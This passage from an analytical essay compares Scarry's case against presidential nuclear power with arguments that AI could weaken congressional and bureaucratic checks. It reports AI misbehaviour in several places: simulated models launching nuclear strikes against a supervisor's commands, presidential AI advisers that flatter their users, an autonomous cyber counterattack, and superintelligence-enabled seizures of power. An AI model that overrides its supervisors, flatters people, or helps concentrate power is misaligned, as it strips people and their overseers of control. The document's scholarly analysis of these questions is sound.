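Scarry's other brake is the legislature, and here the nearest AI argument comes from a law professor. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, described five ways in which AI could increase an American president's power:

1. AI gives attackers new means of disruption, so the president can declare emergencies more or less continuously. The surveillance built for one emergency stays in place for the next.
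2. Prosecutors now have to choose which violations to pursue. If machines detected every violation, the president could enforce every law, including laws that Congress made harsh on the assumption that officials would mostly ignore minor breaches.
3. The First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech. A president could send every citizen a stream of personalized messages and drown out critics without censoring anyone.
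4. AI makes national security decisions harder to inspect and much faster.
5. AI lets the president control the whole executive branch, as the theory of the unitary executive says he should.

For the fourth, Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is official secrecy. Congress depends on the executive for classified information, and even if it obtained the records of an AI system's decision, it might not be able to tell why the system made it.

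Rozenshtein imagines a foreign military's AI probing the control systems of the East Coast's electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning. American software detects the probe in 30 milliseconds and calculates a 99.7% chance that it is reconnaissance for a future attack. In less than a second it selects a counterattack, using permission officials gave in advance. Within three minutes it has disabled foreign air defences and disrupted the attacker's power grid. A Cyber Command officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders when CNN reports it.

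Congress loses its say here much as it does in a nuclear launch. But the president loses hers too, so the scenario has no monarch, unless approving the software in advance counts as ruling through it. The situation is also less urgent than it looks. The software has found signs of a later attack, not an attack in progress, and it rejects blocking the intruder only because a block would be temporary, though even that might have given officials time to wake the president and call congressional leaders. Van Buuren's distinction between a first strike and retaliation applies here, because the people who wrote the software's rules chose how fast it had to act.

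Rozenshtein's other military example, Project Maven, is already in use. This Defense Department programme analyses video with AI, allowing 20 people to do what once took 2,000. That leaves 1,980 fewer people who might object, stall or talk to a reporter. The figure may overstate the loss of human resistance, since these people study images and don't fire weapons, and the remaining 20 can still refuse. But Maven is now used for more than video analysis. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude inside the Maven platform during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Claude continued to process targets after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

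### Friction inside the government

The fifth mechanism concerns civil servants more than Congress. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks presidents have always faced this limit, because no one can supervise nearly three million employees who may delay or misread instructions. AI could do much of the supervising. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo in the government against his likely wishes.

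Rozenshtein asks whether bureaucratic friction might be "a feature, not a bug". Scarry's defence of "clogging" implies that in war it is. Her argument is narrower than his because she judges obstruction by whether it prevents an injury, which justifies slowing a military strike but not a disability payment.

DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, replied in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the larger change would happen inside the Oval Office. He expects presidents to consult a model of their own, with separate agents for subjects such as defence or for tasks such as legal analysis. He asks whether Kennedy, after hearing from his advisers in the Cuban missile crisis, would have used one. Few legal limits would apply, since most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow.

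Scarry complained that nobody tested Eisenhower's case for a strike. DiNapoli's model could include an agent that argues against a plan, which might produce more criticism than Eisenhower heard. But the president could switch that agent off, and it could not resign in protest. DiNapoli also warns that such systems tend to flatter their users.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) covers both brakes. Human subordinates have consciences and careers to consider. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, and a later administration might prosecute them if they break it. AI agents would have no such motives to refuse unless the law required designers to supply a substitute. They also wouldn't leak, and leaks helped to expose the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. The public learned of most of the nuclear crises that Scarry counts only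 decades later, and automated staff would make such delays easier to maintain. Agencies could also act before a court had time to stop them, or act online without revealing that the government was responsible.

O'Keefe and colleagues mostly ask how to keep Congress and the courts informed. They ask whether an AI system could automatically report abuses to a congressional committee, whether Congress should approve each system separately for particular functions, and whether special rules should govern the use of military AI inside the United States. They assume that the executive will have these systems, and none of them wants to exclude AI from government altogether. Scarry doesn't accept the same assumption about nuclear weapons.

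The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* is closer to Scarry on procedure. It criticizes an executive order by President Trump for leaving decisions about AI in war to classified review and private talks among officials, and argues that a democracy should settle them with "a hearing, a vote, or a record". Scarry draws a similar contrast between a declaration of war and a president's private deliberations.

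### Lawful power and seized power

All these writers think that technology can let a few people, or none, do what once took many. None of the works in the table starts from Scarry's first premise, that people form governments to protect themselves from injury. They vary more on her other premises:

| Work | Are the people who carry out orders a check? | Is the legislature a check? | Is the feared power lawful? |
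|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes, especially soldiers, police and officials | Yes, but it may survive only in form | Mostly; nobody has to seize it |
| Future of Life Institute (Davidson) | Yes, as an obstacle to a coup | A coup would bypass it | No |
| Fisher | Yes, including over going to war | Yes, if it has AI of its own | At first, but a leader may seize more |
| *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* | Yes, because the state needs them to fight | Not part of the argument | Law makes little difference |
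| Rozenshtein | Yes, mainly civil servants | Yes | Yes |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Yes, civil servants and service members | Yes | Partly; they also fear unlawful orders |

Rozenshtein's argument is closest to Scarry's on lawfulness. He says his five mechanisms fit within current constitutional doctrine, and he warns of an autocracy that arrives "not through a coup, but through code". But he thinks the country could still choose otherwise, by regulating government AI or giving up unitary executive theory, so the limit he describes is a chosen one, in the terms used for nuclear weapons.

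*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably produce a global dictatorship even if it behaved well, and whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built it first, because whoever controlled it could defeat all opposition. Scarry's slides include a story with the same structure, in which one country invents trap doors that it can place beneath every other nation, and its leader can eliminate a rival's population in a day by opening them. Both writers think the leader's character makes little difference because the danger comes from the technology. In the essay's example, however, the head of a government training programme decides to seize power, whereas Scarry's leader can open the doors without seizing anything because the power already belongs to the office.

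## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Scarry writes about a weapon that governments own and almost never use, whereas AI is a general technology that private companies build and sell. This makes the case against AI weaker than her case against the bomb in some respects and stronger in others.

### Use at home

A president can't use a warhead to arrest a critic or win an election. When Nixon resigned in August 1974, he still had sole authority over thousands of nuclear weapons, but they didn't help him against Congress, the courts or his own party. His resignation is a problem for Scarry's claim that the bomb turned the whole government into a monarchy.

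A government can use AI on its own citizens every day, for surveillance and automated law enforcement, without a war. O'Keefe and colleagues think existing systems could already bring about many of the changes they fear. They call AI "a centralizing technology" because a government can control data centres and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) far more easily than the skills of millions of workers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful new model before an election and denies it to the other.

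The AI case is therefore much stronger on everyday control. But Scarry's argument begins with protection from injury, and a government that watches its citizens has not yet injured them in her sense. A critic would need a broader account of what people form governments to protect in order to apply the social contract to surveillance.

### What the technology makes necessary

Van Buuren's distinction between inherent and chosen limits favours AI over nuclear weapons. A missile can fly without the public's help whatever the country's laws, but a language model doesn't force a government to dismiss the officials whose work it can do, or to let software launch a counterattack without human approval. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the executive only "absent specific countervailing policy measures", so they treat the loss as mostly chosen.

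AI's opacity is harder to remove by choice. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody can yet inspect a model's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept. For now this limit is inherent in the technology, though better research might remove it.

Competition also makes it hard for governments to refuse some uses of AI. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against the American 3,700, but leaders seem unwilling to accept a similar gap in AI because they equate falling behind with defeat. A government that believes this will automate when its rival does. AI can also worsen the nuclear problem directly. New glide weapons use it to steer around sensors and defences, which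 could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Having less time would strengthen the usual excuse for leaving the decision to one person.

The argument from necessity is therefore weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. But the United States also chose to give the president sole authority over their use, and has kept that arrangement since the 1940s, so a chosen limit can last a long time.

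### How many people have to cooperate

Scarry's second brake depends on how many people an operation needs. Suppose a country has a million people in uniform, and one in a hundred would carry out any order. Its ruler can then staff an operation of up to 10,000 people without persuading anyone else. Suppose also that an ordinary war takes 100,000 people. According to AI Frontiers, support work such as medicine and logistics makes up over 90% of military jobs, so assume 90,000 of these people are in support and 10,000 in combat. Finally, suppose automation lets one person do the work of a hundred, as in Project Maven.

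| Operation | People needed | Could the 10,000 do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional war | 100,000 | No |
| War with every combat job automated | 90,000 | No |
| War with support work automated at Maven's rate | 10,900 | Not quite |
| War with all work automated at Maven's rate | 1,000 | Yes |
| Missile launch | About 5 | Yes |

Maven's rate is probably far too high for a whole army, since its staff analyse images and someone still has to repair the vehicles. Even so, the example suggests that robot soldiers alone would change little. Most of the people who could stop a war by refusing to work are in support, and that is also where armed forces use most of their AI. (A supply clerk may not know what an operation is for, however, and so may have less reason to refuse than a rifleman.)

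Automation frees a ruler from having to persuade people once using force takes fewer people than would obey regardless, even if it still takes more than a nuclear launch does. Van Buuren estimates that a highly automated conventional war would need thousands of people, which could already be few enough in a large country.

An automated army would still depend on civilians. A reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* noted that data centres need energy and workers from the country around them, and those workers could strike. A missile crew needs nobody's help once it has the order. AI would therefore free a government from its population less completely than nuclear weapons do, and more gradually. That gives legislators time to require a minimum number of people in military operations, but there may be no single moment that alarms them into doing so.

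### Undoing a decision

Most uses of AI are easier to undo than a nuclear strike. Nobody can recall a launched missile, and no election can reverse the damage it does. A court can free someone jailed because a computer misidentified them, and a new government can shut down a surveillance programme, though neither can help a person killed by an automated strike.

This comparison is unfair to the nuclear case because it sets a nuclear strike against an AI policy. Sole authority is also a policy, and Congress could restrict it next year. The nuclear arrangement has remained reversible for eighty years, even though a nuclear war would not be. With AI, the arrangement itself could become irreversible. *By Strong Default* describes an official who controls a superintelligence and ignores a mandate from Congress to hand it over, and no court or election could correct that.

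The same reader objected that people once made this inference about nuclear weapons, and what followed was dangerous "but not totalitarian". The reader also noted that overwhelming military superiority did not let the United States govern Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. These are good reasons to doubt that a technical lead turns quickly into political control. But they depend on rulers needing human cooperation, so they weaken as machines replace it. Warheads were also never much use for governing people. The AI case is weaker than the nuclear one until someone's power is secure without human cooperation, after which it would be stronger.

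### Private owners

Governments built the bomb, while companies build the leading AI models. Fujimoto and Benz take this difference from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who also noted that AI is digital and changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Private ownership adds another party that can refuse a president, as one owner did in 2026.

In January the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic said in its legal complaint, quoted in *anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that it largely agreed but refused two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Todd Blanche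 of the Justice Department later said that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and his department, "not a tech company".

Courts have split over whether the government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A California judge found in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant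 the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government went further on June 12, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic responded to the letter by withdrawing both models from everyone. By its account, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce's order was lawful. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries. It's also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting, since a person who sends a model a question never receives the underlying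 technology.

Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks later. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had privately agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organizations. Meanwhile, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials approved. The administration completed a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the administration had still not published it.

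A president can thus block a model by letter, without a vote in Congress and on doubtful legal authority, which is much of what Scarry objects to. Making a company build the model he wants is harder, but he may not have to, because a competitor can take the work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

A president has less power over AI models whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Open models prevent a government monopoly, but a government can also download one and retrain it without asking the developer. Private ownership somewhat weakens the comparison for now, because a company can refuse to cooperate with the government. But that refusal expresses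 the judgement of the company's managers, and Scarry wants the consent of the population.

### Machines that refuse

Developers can train an AI model to decline certain orders, which they can't do with a missile. "Law-following AI" would refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether military systems should have legal limits that commanders can't easily override, and whether an enemy could exploit them. If such limits worked, AI could restore some of the resistance it removes.

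If a model could refuse orders, the people who train it would hold the veto. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". This fear has some basis, because copies of a model share the same training and a single decision by its developer could stop all of them, whereas soldiers each decide separately whether to refuse. Voters also didn't choose the developer. *By Strong Default* suggests laws that would open the training process to public audit, but its author isn't sure how they would work. If a model's refusals were made permanent, any mistakes its designers had made would be permanent too.

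Disobedience does not always prevent violence, either. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2025 simulations in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models that have since been superseded, and found cases where a model launched a nuclear strike in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

Even a reliable law-following model would replace only part of what Scarry values in soldiers. The British troops whom Churchill wanted to send to Russia objected because they had had enough of fighting, not because their orders were illegal, so a law-following model would have gone. Such a model could help to prevent a massacre or a coup, but a government couldn't learn from its obedience whether the population supported the war. It might do more for Scarry's other brake, the congressional vote on going to war. A model that refused to start a war without that vote would enforce Article I more strictly than any army has,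 provided that the president couldn't replace it.

### Bans and wide access

Scarry wants every nuclear state to abolish its arsenal. The nearest proposal for AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

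An international ban of this kind would be harder to verify than nuclear disarmament. Fujimoto and Benz cite the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and AI has no equivalent test. The ban might also miss much of the problem, since many of the changes that worry O'Keefe and colleagues don't require superintelligence. And a new department would give the executive more power over AI unless Congress limited it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model only temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

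Scarry also thinks the whole population should share authority over the country's power to injure. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues against applying this to AI by giving everyone access to the most powerful models. AI may produce cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, and training a model keeps getting cheaper, so giving many people early access makes later control more difficult. Defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can overwhelm them by starting two pandemics at once. The author thinks only a central authority, probably the American and Chinese governments, could prevent such attacks. Ordinary people might still live well, because supporting them would cost the rulers very little.

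*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is more optimistic about rulers. It compares advanced AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because its owner could use it to make better AI and new weapons. But it argues that dictators have done most of their harm out of greed, ignorance and fear of rivals, and that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have little reason for these. It puts the chance that one person's lasting control would turn out well at 90 to 99%.

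In a reply to the first essay, a reader objected that many powerful people enjoy dominating others, so a slight preference for kindness is a poor safeguard. Like *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, the reader attributes democracy to firearms, and adds that people stay free only if they have "threat-value", the ability to hurt their rulers. North Korea's government can threaten foreign states with nuclear weapons, but its citizens can't threaten their government. The reader concluded that cheap weapons that favour the attacker are good.

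The optimistic percentage is, as its author admits, a guess about a situation nobody has ever been in. Even if the guess is right, there is still up to a one in ten chance of a bad outcome that nobody could reverse. But the reader's remedy fails by Scarry's own standard. Someone with a home-made pathogen could kill millions of people without anyone's consent, so handing out such weapons would create many monarchs in her sense. The soldiers she admires restrained their governments by refusing to injure people, which is different from having the power to injure everyone.

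Her principle makes more sense if people share authority over the weapon while a few hold the weapon itself. *Extreme concentration* concedes that control by a small group would be much better if the group took direction from a democratic system. But the group would have to obey, and governments have secured that obedience partly through the large number of people needed to run an army. Eliminating nuclear weapons is a simpler remedy because nobody then has to decide who keeps them.

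### Section 1638

Congress has already made a rule about AI in nuclear decisions, Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, the annual defence act. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that helped develop the rule, describes it as keeping the final authorization under human control. The text of the section is more limited and sets no penalty. It begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, and then states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

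The humans in that phrase are the people who carry out the order, and the section treats the decision as the president's. It keeps in place the few officers whose dissent Scarry hopes for, but gives them no right to refuse and gives Congress no part in the decision.

A draft of the 2027 act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026, is stricter. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing targets. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never give up this decision anyway, which is why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed so easily in 2024 that AI should not make it. If so, a president would lose nothing under the prohibition, because he could obey it and still order a nuclear strike without asking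 anyone.
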